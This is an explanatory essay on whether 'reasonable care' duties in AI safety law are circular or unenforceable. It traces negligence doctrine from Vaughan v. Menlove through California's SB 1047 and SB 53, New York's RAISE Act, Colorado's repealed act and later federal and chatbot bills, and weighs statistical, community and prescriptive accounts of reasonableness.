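# Are "reasonable care" duties in AI safety law circular or unenforceable?

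## What a duty of reasonable care is

A duty of reasonable care is a legal obligation to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the same circumstances. It is the usual measure of fault in negligence, the civil wrong of harming someone by failing to take the care owed to them. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, it applies to drivers, surgeons, landlords and manufacturers. Some recent AI safety bills have borrowed this standard, which is much older than AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most advanced AI models to exercise "reasonable care" against severe harms. Critics object that the phrase is circular and unenforceable.

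### The four elements of negligence

A person who sues for negligence must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. The textbook chapter *Negligence Torts*, from VCU Pressbooks, uses the example of a house painter whose bucket lands on the homeowner's car. Suppose he had set the bucket on top of his ladder without hooking it on.

First, the painter must have owed the homeowner a duty of care. This is seldom in doubt in California, because the state's Civil Code imposes a general duty of care on everyone. Judges make exceptions only for whole categories of cases, and only where public policy clearly supports them, according to the authorities collected in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), an official jury instruction with notes. One exception covers financial loss without injury or property damage. In 2019, after a large gas leak, the California Supreme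 Court held that the gas company had no duty to guard against such losses. Similarly, a café next door that lost an afternoon's business while the painter scrubbed the pavement would probably get nothing from him.

Breach means that the painter's conduct fell below the care required. A claimant usually tries to show this by naming a precaution the defendant did not take, here a hook that would have held the bucket. Courts often compare the cost of the precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent, a test known as the Hand formula. An accident does not by itself prove a breach. In *Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks* (1856), reprinted in CALI's law-school casebook chapter *Negligence*, a water company's fire plug had worked for 25 years until the extreme frost of 1855 forced it loose and water flooded a house. The company won. Baron Alderson, one of the judges, said that a reasonable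 man prepares for the temperatures of ordinary years, and that the company had done so.

Causation means that the breach led to the harm. If a lorry had knocked the whole ladder over, the bucket would have fallen even with the hook in place, so the missing hook would have made no difference. Damage is the loss itself. If the bucket had hit the painter's own car, the homeowner would have had no claim, however careless the painter was. If it had smashed the toe of a homeowner who played professional football, the painter would have owed far more than the cost of a car repair for the same carelessness.

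Jurors in California get a shorter list, which leaves out duty because the judge decides that question. They must find that the defendant was negligent, that the claimant suffered harm, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing it.

### The haystack case

The painter might say he had honestly done his best. A Shropshire landowner tried that defence in *Vaughan v. Menlove*, which the Court of Common Pleas decided in 1837.

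Menlove had built a rick, or stack, of hay near the edge of his land, close to two cottages that Vaughan owned and let to tenants. Badly stacked hay can ferment and heat up until it catches fire. People disagreed about how dangerous the state of this hay was, but Menlove kept hearing warnings for five weeks. He had insured his stock, and when somebody advised him to take the rick down to avoid all danger, he said that "he would chance it". He did make an opening through the rick as a kind of chimney, which may have made matters worse. The rick burst into flames, and the fire spread to his barn and stables and then to the cottages, which burned down. Vaughan put their value at £500.

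At the trial Mr Justice Patteson told the jury to consider whether Menlove had been grossly negligent, and added that Menlove had to use the reasonable caution of a prudent man. The jury found for Vaughan. Menlove's side then sought a new trial, arguing that ordinary prudence was "too uncertain to afford any criterion". They said the jury should have been asked whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement. If he had, he should not have to pay for the "misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". His counsel, R. V. Richards, pointed out that Patteson himself, in an earlier case about bills of exchange (written promises of payment that people traded like money), had said he never could understand what it meant to ask what would make a prudent man suspicious. Richards added that the courts had since stopped using the prudent man standard in such cases.

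All four judges refused. Chief Justice Tindal thought the uncertain rule was the one that judged each defendant by his own best judgement. It would leave "so vague a line as to afford no rule at all", because people's judgement was "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". The law of bailment, which deals with people who hold goods belonging to others, had long used the prudent man as its standard. Someone who borrowed a horse had to pay if thieves took it because he had left the stable door open, but not if he had put it safely in the stable. Tindal also said that juries had always been able to apply the test. Mr Justice Park thought that, after five weeks of warnings, the only reason to change the verdict would be to increase the damages. Mr Justice Vaughan, who shared the claimant's surname, took "he would chance it" as a reference to the insurance.

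Tindal gave a reason to prefer the prudent man to the defendant's own conscience as a test, but he did not make the prudent man precise. Juries had always reached verdicts, but that does not prove that two juries would have reached the same one. The choice of test may hardly have mattered on these facts, since the defendant risked his neighbour's cottages while his own stock was insured and so had a weak claim to have done his honest best.

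Lawyers often treat the case as the reasonable person's first appearance. In *The Many Faces of the Reasonable Person*, the legal philosopher John Gardner says only that this is "widely claimed", and Tindal believed he was applying an old rule to new facts. The judges extended that rule to a dispute between neighbours who had no contract and no borrowed goods between them. The objective standard, as lawyers now call it, entered this part of the law when the judges refused to measure a person's conduct by that person's own judgement.

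Reasonable care can be a demanding standard. California courts expect a teenage driver to drive as carefully as an adult and make no allowance for a driver's mental disability, according to the notes to the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 700. Basic Standard of Care* (2025).

On Gardner's account, the reasonable person is someone who has good enough reasons for whatever is in question, whether an action, a belief or a fear. He is neither an average person nor a perfect one, and he can make mistakes as long as they are reasonable. The standard does not specify which reasons count, and Gardner saw a danger in that because whoever applies it can bring prejudices to it. His example, from the legal scholar Mayo Moran, is that courts have often excused boys who gave in to the temptation of dangerous play but seldom seem to have considered the same excuse for girls.

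In an American negligence trial, the judge states the standard and the jury applies it. The jury's instructions can be very short. Under the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2024), jurors learn that negligence is the failure to use reasonable care and that they "must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted". A judge may take that question away from them only if the evidence allows one answer, as Alderson thought it did in the case of the frozen fire plug. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, has the same division, leaving breach to the jury wherever "reasonable minds can differ" (quoted in Steenson 2023). In England, where juries have almost disappeared from negligence cases, a judge now does both jobs.

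Lawyers class the jury's answer as a finding of fact, so, as Gardner stressed, the reasons behind it do not become law for the next case. A second jury hearing a case about another unhooked bucket decides afresh, unless a court or legislature has since settled what painters must do.

### Rules, standards and statutes

Lawyers call "reasonable care" a standard, as opposed to a rule. A rule attaches a fixed legal result to one or more facts. Korobkin's *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (2000) gives the example of a 65-mile-an-hour speed limit, which anyone driving at 66 has broken. A standard leaves the result to be judged on the facts of each case. California's "basic speed law", *CA Veh Code § 22350* (2024), prohibits driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent" given the weather, visibility, traffic and road. In thick fog, that could mean 30 miles an hour. California drivers must obey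 both the fixed limit and the basic speed law, as Los Angeles County Public Works' *Speed Limits* explains.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards, when somebody applies it to what a person did. Rules typically cost more to write, while standards tend to cost more to use, both for people trying to work out what they may do and for the courts that judge them later. Kaplow also argues that people's conduct is more likely to match the law's content when they can cheaply find out what a rule requires. The distinction doesn't depend on length or detail, so a rule can be as simple as a number on a sign or run to pages of exceptions.

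The basic speed law also shows that a statute can set a standard of reasonableness. Most negligence law is common law, built up by judges case by case, and California drivers owe a common-law duty to keep a lookout and control their cars regardless of the Vehicle Code. The statutory duty differs slightly in that a driver who breaks the basic speed law is automatically negligent ("negligence per se"), although an injured person must still prove harm and causation, as the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 706. Basic Speed Law (Veh. Code, § 22350)* (2025) explains. A driver can breach this standard even while obeying the posted limit.

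A legislature that writes a duty of reasonable care into a statute can go beyond the common law. It can choose who owes the duty and which official may enforce it, and it can penalize careless conduct that has hurt nobody.

### Enforcement before and after harm

The common law of negligence applies mostly after an accident. The remedy is damages, money meant to make good the loss, and without a loss there is no claim. Regulators can act earlier. An inspector can visit a restaurant that has never had a fire, and depending on the statute, the regulator can then fine the owner or order a change. The regulator first judges whether the firm took enough care, and the firm can often challenge that decision in court. Where the regulator has to ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it, a judge decides without a jury.

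The legal economist Steven Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, compared the two methods with a worked example. A restaurant without sprinklers has a 4% chance of a fire that would do $100,000 of harm, an expected loss of $4,000. Sprinklers cost $2,000 and cut the chance to 1%, so they are worth installing because they reduce the expected loss by $3,000. Checking whether a restaurant has sprinklers costs $500. A regulator might check every restaurant, but a court checks only after a fire. Owners who expect to pay for any fire they negligently cause will install sprinklers, because $2,000 is less than $4,000. The chance of a fire is then 1%, so the court's checks cost an average of $5 per restaurant. Random inspections would save the regulator money, but in Shavell's model the negligence rule is still cheaper.

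Courts look at few cases, so they can examine each one closely. Shavell gave this as a reason why a trial over a restaurant fire usually considers more factors than the fire code does. For the same reason, he thought a firm that had satisfied its regulator should still be open to a negligence claim. California likewise allows a negligence claim against a driver who kept to the posted speed limit.

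The model assumes that courts and regulators never make mistakes, that the victim always sues, and that the owner can pay. The last assumption matters a lot, because an owner with only $20,000 to lose faces an expected bill of $800 without sprinklers and will not spend $2,000 to avoid it. Shavell cited this problem and the difficulty of proving what caused a harm as reasons to keep regulation alongside negligence.

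### The two charges

Opponents of the AI bills have tended to run together two complaints that need different evidence. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from Chamber of Progress, collects remarks about an early version of SB 1047. In those remarks, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objected to a "chillingly vague enforcement regime", and one of its fellows, Jon Askonas, complained that developers would be at the mercy of regulators who would decide what was unreasonable.

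The circularity objection is about what "reasonable care" means. Reasonable care is the care that a reasonable person would take, and *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an explanatory summary of the bill, explained "unreasonable risk" as "a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable". Critics say that applying either definition requires a prior judgment about what is reasonable, so a developer can't learn from the statute which tests to run or how much risk is too much.

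The charge of unenforceability is about proof and remedies. Whoever alleges a breach has to show that particular conduct fell short, and a judge who grants an injunction has to specify what the firm must do or stop doing. Critics argue that if the standard gives no basis for choosing one precaution over another, nobody can prove a breach or draft the order.

A law can be circular or unenforceable without being both. For example, a by-law might ban "improper behaviour" in a park and define it as behaviour that a proper person would avoid. That definition is circular, but a warden could still fine people under the by-law. A law requiring drivers to check their mirrors every eight seconds would be clear, but a police officer at the roadside would have almost no way to prove that anyone had broken it.

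## AI laws that adopted the standard and then dropped it

Legislatures in three American states passed AI bills in 2024 and 2025 with duties that depended on what was reasonable. California's SB 1047 and a Colorado act required developers to take reasonable care, and New York's RAISE Act banned them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and legislators repealed the Colorado and New York duties in the spring of 2026.

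### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It dealt with "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It mainly covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train.

Early versions of the bill asked developers for "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause such a harm. Many opponents thought this meant proving a model safe in every possible use, which a group of Caltech researchers called virtually impossible. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), these opponents had misread the bill, because its definition of reasonable assurance expressly excluded "full certainty or practical certainty".

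Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised a more practical objection in a July letter to the Assembly (Anthropic, 2024). It complained that the state could sue a company for large penalties before any harm occurred, although nobody yet knew which safety practices worked. As evidence, it said its senior staff had spent months drafting its own safety framework and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic wanted the state to require companies to publish a safety framework but let them decide its contents. Under this proposal, the state could act before any harm only if a company had no framework or lied about it, or if there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, the quality of the framework would count in deciding whether the company had taken "reasonable care".

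Legislators accepted part of this in August, when they amended SB 1047 to replace "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and drop a planned agency, the Frontier Model Division. Brookings expected "reasonable care", which critics of these bills call empty, to demand less of developers but make the law more predictable, since courts had applied it for centuries and had much less experience with "reasonable assurance".

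### What the final bill required

Section 22603 of the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe protections that, if they worked, would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model with an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it.

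Before release, the developer also had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat its tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The section banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Read literally, that ban was stricter than a duty of care, because a developer could take all reasonable care and still break it. For example, a developer might run every test known at the time and find nothing, and somebody might later show that the model could help to make a pathogen. A court could have avoided finding a violation by judging the risk on what the developer could have known at the time, but the bill did not specify whether it should.

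Much of the section set specific requirements that did not depend on what was reasonable. Developers would have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol, send the Attorney General a compliance statement signed by a senior officer, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. From 2026, they would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. For the open-ended duties, the bill directed developers to consider industry best practices and official guidance, and it listed four considerations for judging their care, mostly about the protocol.

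### Could the state act before a disaster?

Some of the bill's supporters thought the August amendments had ruined it as a preventive law. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, wrote in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* that the bill could now basically be used only after something really bad had happened. He was relying on a summary of the changes and wrote before the Assembly had voted. Brookings made the weaker claim that the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred.

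The enrolled bill, the version sent to the governor, gave the Attorney General more power than either account suggests. Section 22606(a) allowed a civil action for any violation of the chapter. To win a civil penalty from a developer for breaking its safety duties, the Attorney General had to show that the violation had caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that it amounted to "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation. A developer that had spent $200 million on that computing power could have owed up to $20 million for a first violation.

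The same list included injunctions as a separate item, with no such condition. If a developer had started training a covered model without writing a protocol, the Attorney General could have asked a judge to order one, even if the model had hurt nobody and posed no imminent danger. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) noted that the Attorney General could still enforce the entire bill by injunction before any harm occurred, and worried that an official might overreach.

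The critics were right that a company could not be fined for careless testing that had done no damage and posed no imminent danger. It risked only a court order. "Imminent" could also have been hard to apply, because the bill did not define it and a dangerous model might sit on a company's servers for months before anyone misused it.

### The arguments over SB 1047

Marcus also found the reasonable care standard "somewhat weak". He expected companies worth billions or trillions of dollars to fight any case for years, and he thought some would take the risk and let their lawyers deal with the consequences. He still wanted Newsom to sign the bill, partly because it would protect whistleblowers and might make companies think harder about safety.

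Other supporters stressed how little the bill changed. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, told Marcus that AI developers already had to take reasonable care "just like everyone else", but that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, can't deter people who don't know it applies to them. Brookings took a similar view. So did Kohler and Klaus (2024) in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*. They thought the bill mostly clarified what a developer would need to do to meet an existing standard, but added that it would have given the state new power to act against companies that refused to test advanced models.

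If they were right, developers still had a duty of reasonable care after the veto, but they had to work out for themselves what it required, and injured people were left to sue after the event. The argument weakens the charge that the standard is unusable, since courts routinely use it. It also makes the bill look less important than either side claimed.

Opponents called the bill vague, but they often meant parts other than the reasonable care standard. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, three organisations that support openly released AI models, wrote to Wiener about vague definitions and computing thresholds that would soon be outdated, according to Andrews in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. In July, Anthropic had described the proposed agency's mandate as "broad yet vague". It had also asked legislators to delete a vague catch-all category of critical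 harm, but the final bill still covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity.

Anthropic's comments in August came closer to addressing the standard itself. The company feared that making auditors check compliance with every requirement in the bill, including those about reasonable care, could distract them from the main safety questions. Even so, it thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) listed Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents, who worried about innovation. OpenAI also argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government.

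### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main complaint was that it selected models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large one. He wanted regulation to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

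In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) did not mention reasonable care or call the bill vague. He wrote that the consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable", but he stated this as a general aim and did not claim that SB 1047 failed to meet it.

The reasons Newsom gave publicly in his veto message probably don't fully explain the veto. A year later he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. He may have changed his mind about size thresholds after hearing from the expert group he set up at the time of the veto. But SB 53 left out the duty of care and the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, and the industry found it much easier to accept.

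### SB 53 and published frameworks

SB 53 requires large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover several topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) sets out the requirements section by section. The law took effect in January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

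Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to persuade a court that a developer's precautions fell below reasonable care, whereas under SB 53 it can be enough to show that the developer promised a test in its framework and did not run it.

The weakness is that a company chooses its own promises. Anthropic had warned Newsom in its August 2024 letter that if the law required only transparency, a company could announce very weak safety practices and suffer nothing worse than public disapproval. It also wanted a stronger incentive, such as greater liability for catastrophes. Anthropic nevertheless endorsed SB 53 in 2025 and praised it for relying on disclosure, in contrast to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Mozilla and its allies had made the opposite complaint about SB 1047, that it was too vague.

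### New York removes its ban

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred big AI companies from releasing any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by certain weapons or by an AI system doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The act defined many other terms but did not define "unreasonable risk".

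The Attorney General could ask for an injunction and for penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a later violation, even if there was no harm or imminent threat. In principle, New York could therefore have fined a company for a reckless release that hurt nobody. Under SB 1047, California could have done so only if the danger was imminent.

In December, Governor Kathy Hochul sent back the bill with its text crossed out and replaced by wording almost identical to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Her version removed the ban and a requirement for detailed safety standards that would reasonably reduce the risk of harm. AI companies had been pressing for a law closer to California's, and Leading the Future, a pro-AI political group, had begun advertising against Bores, who was running for Congress.

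City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes the negotiations that followed as a near stalemate, with the governor treating her draft as a best offer. Legislators won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, where California allows 15 days, and a new state office to oversee AI. They also secured a requirement that developers explain how they "handle" risks, instead of how they "approach" them as in Hochul's draft, but they did not get the ban back. Hochul signed the original act on 19 December on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it.

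She did object in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A longer extract in Berman and Oberfield (2025) shows that she wanted to add, among other things, published frameworks with "standardized criteria". This is the best evidence that vagueness helped to end one of these duties. However, her complaint was about the bill's obligations in general, and the memorandum came after she had proposed California's text.

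Federal pressure is a weaker explanation here. President Trump signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December, two days after Hochul returned her draft. His plans were already public, but Hochul presented the law as protecting New Yorkers when the federal government would not.

The rewritten act became law on 27 March 2026 and takes effect in January 2027. The original was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, so the ban may have been in force for about a week. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* confirms that the new version removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The Attorney General can seek those penalties if a large developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or makes a false statement about its safety work. The section on violations no longer mentions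 injunctions.

The amended act still refers to reasonableness. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, the deadline for reporting an incident can run from when a developer has facts that support a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. The ban on false statements exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The legislature's findings add that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". But the findings explain why legislators acted and impose no duty, and the act no longer prohibits developers from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The act also leaves other law in place, so a New Yorker injured by a model can still sue for negligence.

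### Colorado repeals its duty of care

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Companies that developed or used these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The act presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it met certain listed requirements. Only the state's Attorney General could enforce it.

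When Polis signed the act, he warned that it would create a complex set of compliance rules and might hold back the industry. He also disliked that it targeted discriminatory results regardless of intent. Legislators delayed the start date from February to June 2026, then repealed the act in May 2026 through SB 26-189, so the duty never took effect.

Federal pressure was stronger in Colorado than in New York. According to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Trump's December order told federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws and threatened some of the states' broadband funding. The order cited Colorado's act as an example of what was wrong with state regulation. Colorado's Attorney General, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive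 Discussion Draft* (2026). The AI company xAI challenged the Colorado act in court.

It is hard to say how much each of these mattered. Polis worried about the burden on companies a year and a half before Trump's order, and the legislature had already voted to delay the law. The order and the lawsuit gave opponents more reasons to drop the standard.

Of the three governors, only Hochul gave a lack of specificity as a main reason for changing the law, and none argued that reasonable care was circular. The most consistent pattern is that companies and governors preferred duties to publish and report over duties that let the state challenge a decision to release a product. A precise ban on releasing certain models might therefore have met just as much resistance.

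### Attempts to bring the duty back

The idea returned in Congress in 2026, when Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, released a draft bill that would place a duty of care on AI developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users. This duty is broader than the one in SB 1047, which covered only catastrophes.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. Its central test does not use the phrase "reasonable care" but requires a similar judgement. The test uses the term "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is.

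The test resembles the Hand formula, but it weighs the benefits of the whole model against the risk that remains, instead of assessing one precaution at a time. A very useful model might therefore pass even if its developer had skipped a cheap precaution.

Private assessors would be the first to apply the test. The Commerce Department would license independent organisations to review developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An assessor could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out not to meet the test, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

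The bill has not had a floor vote. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined AI package in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). By late November the sponsors were still rewriting the bill. The original would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would keep state laws that gave more protection, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text was not yet out. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and a new Congress will sit in January.

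The most active supporters of a duty of care are concerned with chatbots. On 30 November the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which published *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), called for imposing the duty on chatbot companies, citing claims that Character.AI's products had contributed to several teenagers' suicides. These cases are easier to picture than a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, and they involve identifiable victims.

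In September, Governor Newsom signed a California law that requires companies to assess the risks that companion chatbots pose to children and to document measures that "reasonably mitigate" them, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. So Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, later accepted a reasonableness test for AI in a narrower setting.

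From January 2027, New York will ban chatbots from a list of behaviours with under-18s, such as claiming to be human, flattering them or encouraging them to keep conversations secret. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) gives the full list. Companies will still have to work out when friendly encouragement becomes flattery. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that several of the categories were broad or undefined, which could complicate enforcement (*New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids*, 2026).

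A New Jersey bill, A5607, would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). A court would not have to decide what a careful company would have done, but an injured user would still have to show that the chatbot caused the injury. The bill went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 19 October. As of November, neither house had passed it, according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*.

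## Whether the definition of reasonable care is circular

The charge of circularity is as much a charge against ordinary negligence law as against the AI bills, since both measure conduct by the same imaginary person. The argument has four steps:

1. Reasonable care is the care that a reasonable person would take.
2. A reasonable person is someone who takes reasonable care.
3. So reasonable care is whatever care people take when they take reasonable care.
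4. That would be true however much or little care was reasonable, so the definition says nothing.

The first step is the law's formula, and the last two follow if the second is right. The second step is true as a description, because reasonable people do take reasonable care. But the argument needs it to be a definition, with no other way of telling who is reasonable. Suppose a building code defined safe wiring as the wiring that a qualified electrician would install. The code would not be circular just because qualified electricians install safe wiring, since anyone can check who is qualified by asking to see a certificate.

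Most theories of reasonableness reject the second step because they offer some other way to recognise a reasonable person. Baron Alderson had already done this in the case of the frozen fire plug, where his reasonable man was guided by "those considerations which ordinarily regulate the conduct of human affairs" (quoted in Jaeger 2021, *The Empirical Reasonable Person*). To apply that definition, a juror has to think about what people take into account when they lay pipes or stack hay.

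Such a definition is open, not circular. A recipe that calls for salt "to taste" gives no quantity, but the cook can find one by tasting the soup. A circular recipe would call for "the right amount of salt, meaning the amount that is right", which gives the cook no way to find the quantity. Zipursky (2015), in *Reasonableness In and Out of Negligence Law*, makes a similar distinction. He accepts that "reasonable" is vague and has several meanings, but he thinks legal theorists have been too quick to confuse either fault with having no meaning.

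### What people ordinarily do

On the statistical account, a reasonable person does what people ordinarily do. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a paper comparing AI models' legal judgements with people's, uses the example of a spill in a grocery store. If stores usually clean up a spill within ten minutes, then ten minutes is reasonable, and somebody with a stopwatch could discover this without any prior idea of reasonableness. The paper also describes the opposing view, that reasonable care is a judgement about appropriate behaviour and not just a count of what people do.

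Many scholars trace the statistical account to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1881 that "a certain average of conduct" was necessary to the general welfare. Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, thinks they have misread him, because Holmes was writing about how prudent men usually act. The difference matters because a researcher has to decide who is prudent before working out their average conduct, and if the test is whether they take reasonable care, the definition is circular again. The statistical account avoids this by averaging everyone's conduct.

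Counting everyone's conduct also has drawbacks, because texting at the wheel would be reasonable care if most drivers did it. The legal philosopher Peter Westen, whom Tobia quotes, objected that average people sometimes behave very differently from how their community thinks they should, and are held responsible for it. Justice Stephen Breyer of the US Supreme Court mocked the idea in a 2004 dissent about a 17-year-old. He wrote that the reasonable person test did not require a court to pretend that the boy was the statistically average person, whom he took to be a married, working white woman of 35 with a high-school education. In the UK Supreme Court, Lord Reed wrote in 2014 that the reasonable man was a legal fiction, as were the other passengers on the "Clapham omnibus", the London bus that English judges traditionally imagine the ordinary man riding.

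These are good objections, but they are about the account giving wrong answers. A circular definition would give no answer.

### What the community accepts

Another definition based on facts about people treats conduct as reasonable if the community finds it acceptable. Miller and Perry (2012), in *The Reasonable Person*, reject every definition based on observed practice or opinion. They write that "only normative definitions are logically acceptable", meaning definitions based on a moral principle. In a passage quoted by Jaeger, they add that it is impossible, not merely difficult, for a juror to learn the standard from familiarity with society.

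Their argument comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of combining individual judgements into a collective one. Miller (2013), in *Community Standards*, sets out the model for obscenity law and notes that he and Perry had also applied it to negligence. Each person sorts all possible acts into permitted and forbidden. Nobody may forbid everything, and neither may the community. Miller then looks for a way of combining these views that meets four conditions:

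- If everybody holds the same view, the community standard is that view.
- If everybody becomes more permissive, the standard does not become stricter.
- Everybody's view counts equally.
- No act gets special treatment in advance, because there is no objective way to compare one act with another.

A majority vote can't do this. Suppose three villagers know nine ways to stack hay. Each thinks three of them are safe, and no two villagers approve of the same one. Two of the three villagers then object to each method, so a majority vote would ban all nine. Requiring a bigger majority to ban a method doesn't help in a bigger village, because if 100 villagers disagreed in the same pattern, 99 of them would object to each method.

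Miller proves that any rule meeting the four conditions must require unanimity to forbid an act, as long as each person permits at least as many acts as there are people. A single eccentric neighbour who approved of Menlove's hayrick would then have been enough to clear him, and in a large community almost nothing would be negligent.

The theorem therefore shows that a definition based on community opinion would be uselessly lax unless it gave up one of the conditions, not that it would be circular. The result is also less worrying for a small group. In Miller's working paper *The "Reasonable Man" and other legal standards*, a related rule requires a jury to agree unanimously before it finds a defendant negligent. Twelve jurors who have heard the same evidence can often agree, but the population of California could not.

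The condition that no act can be compared objectively with another is plausible for obscene books but much less plausible for precautions, because many precautions vary in amount. Miller (2025), in *The Limits of Tolerance*, shows that workable rules exist when the options lie on a line. To adapt one of his examples to driving speeds, suppose one person accepts any speed between 10 and 60 miles an hour, another accepts 20 to 30, and another 40 to 50. A majority vote on each speed would allow 25 and 45 but forbid 35, which makes no sense. If the community instead takes the median of the three lower limits and the median of the three upper limits, it gets a sensible range of 20 to 50.

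Miller and Perry's conclusion therefore seems too strong for questions of degree, such as how many weeks an AI developer should spend on testing. It has more force where experts disagree about the kind of safeguard, for example if one wants dangerous material removed from the training data and another wants tighter security against theft. The theorem by itself also doesn't rule out the statistical account, because the theorem is about combining opinions on what is acceptable, not counting what people do. *Good Faith Performance*, their later article about contract law, separates common moral views from common practice and rejects both, but it calls definitions of community standards "either theoretically unsound or impractical", and an impractical definition can still have a meaning.

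### What people ought to do

Under prescriptive accounts, a reasonable person does what people ought to do. Jaeger describes the two leading versions in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*. The economic version applies the Hand formula to each precaution. The Kantian version starts from the idea that everyone is free and equal, so it is unreasonable to impose a significant risk on others without their consent. The strictest Kantians ignore the burden of removing the risk.

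Suppose a precaution would cost a company $3 million and prevent an expected $2 million of harm to its neighbours. Under the economic definition of reasonable care, the company could skip it. Under a strict Kantian definition, it could not if the risk was significant. Both definitions explain who the reasonable person is without using the word "reasonable", so neither is circular, although someone still has to judge which risks are significant. A statute requiring "reasonable care" does not specify which definition applies, which is a problem for developers.

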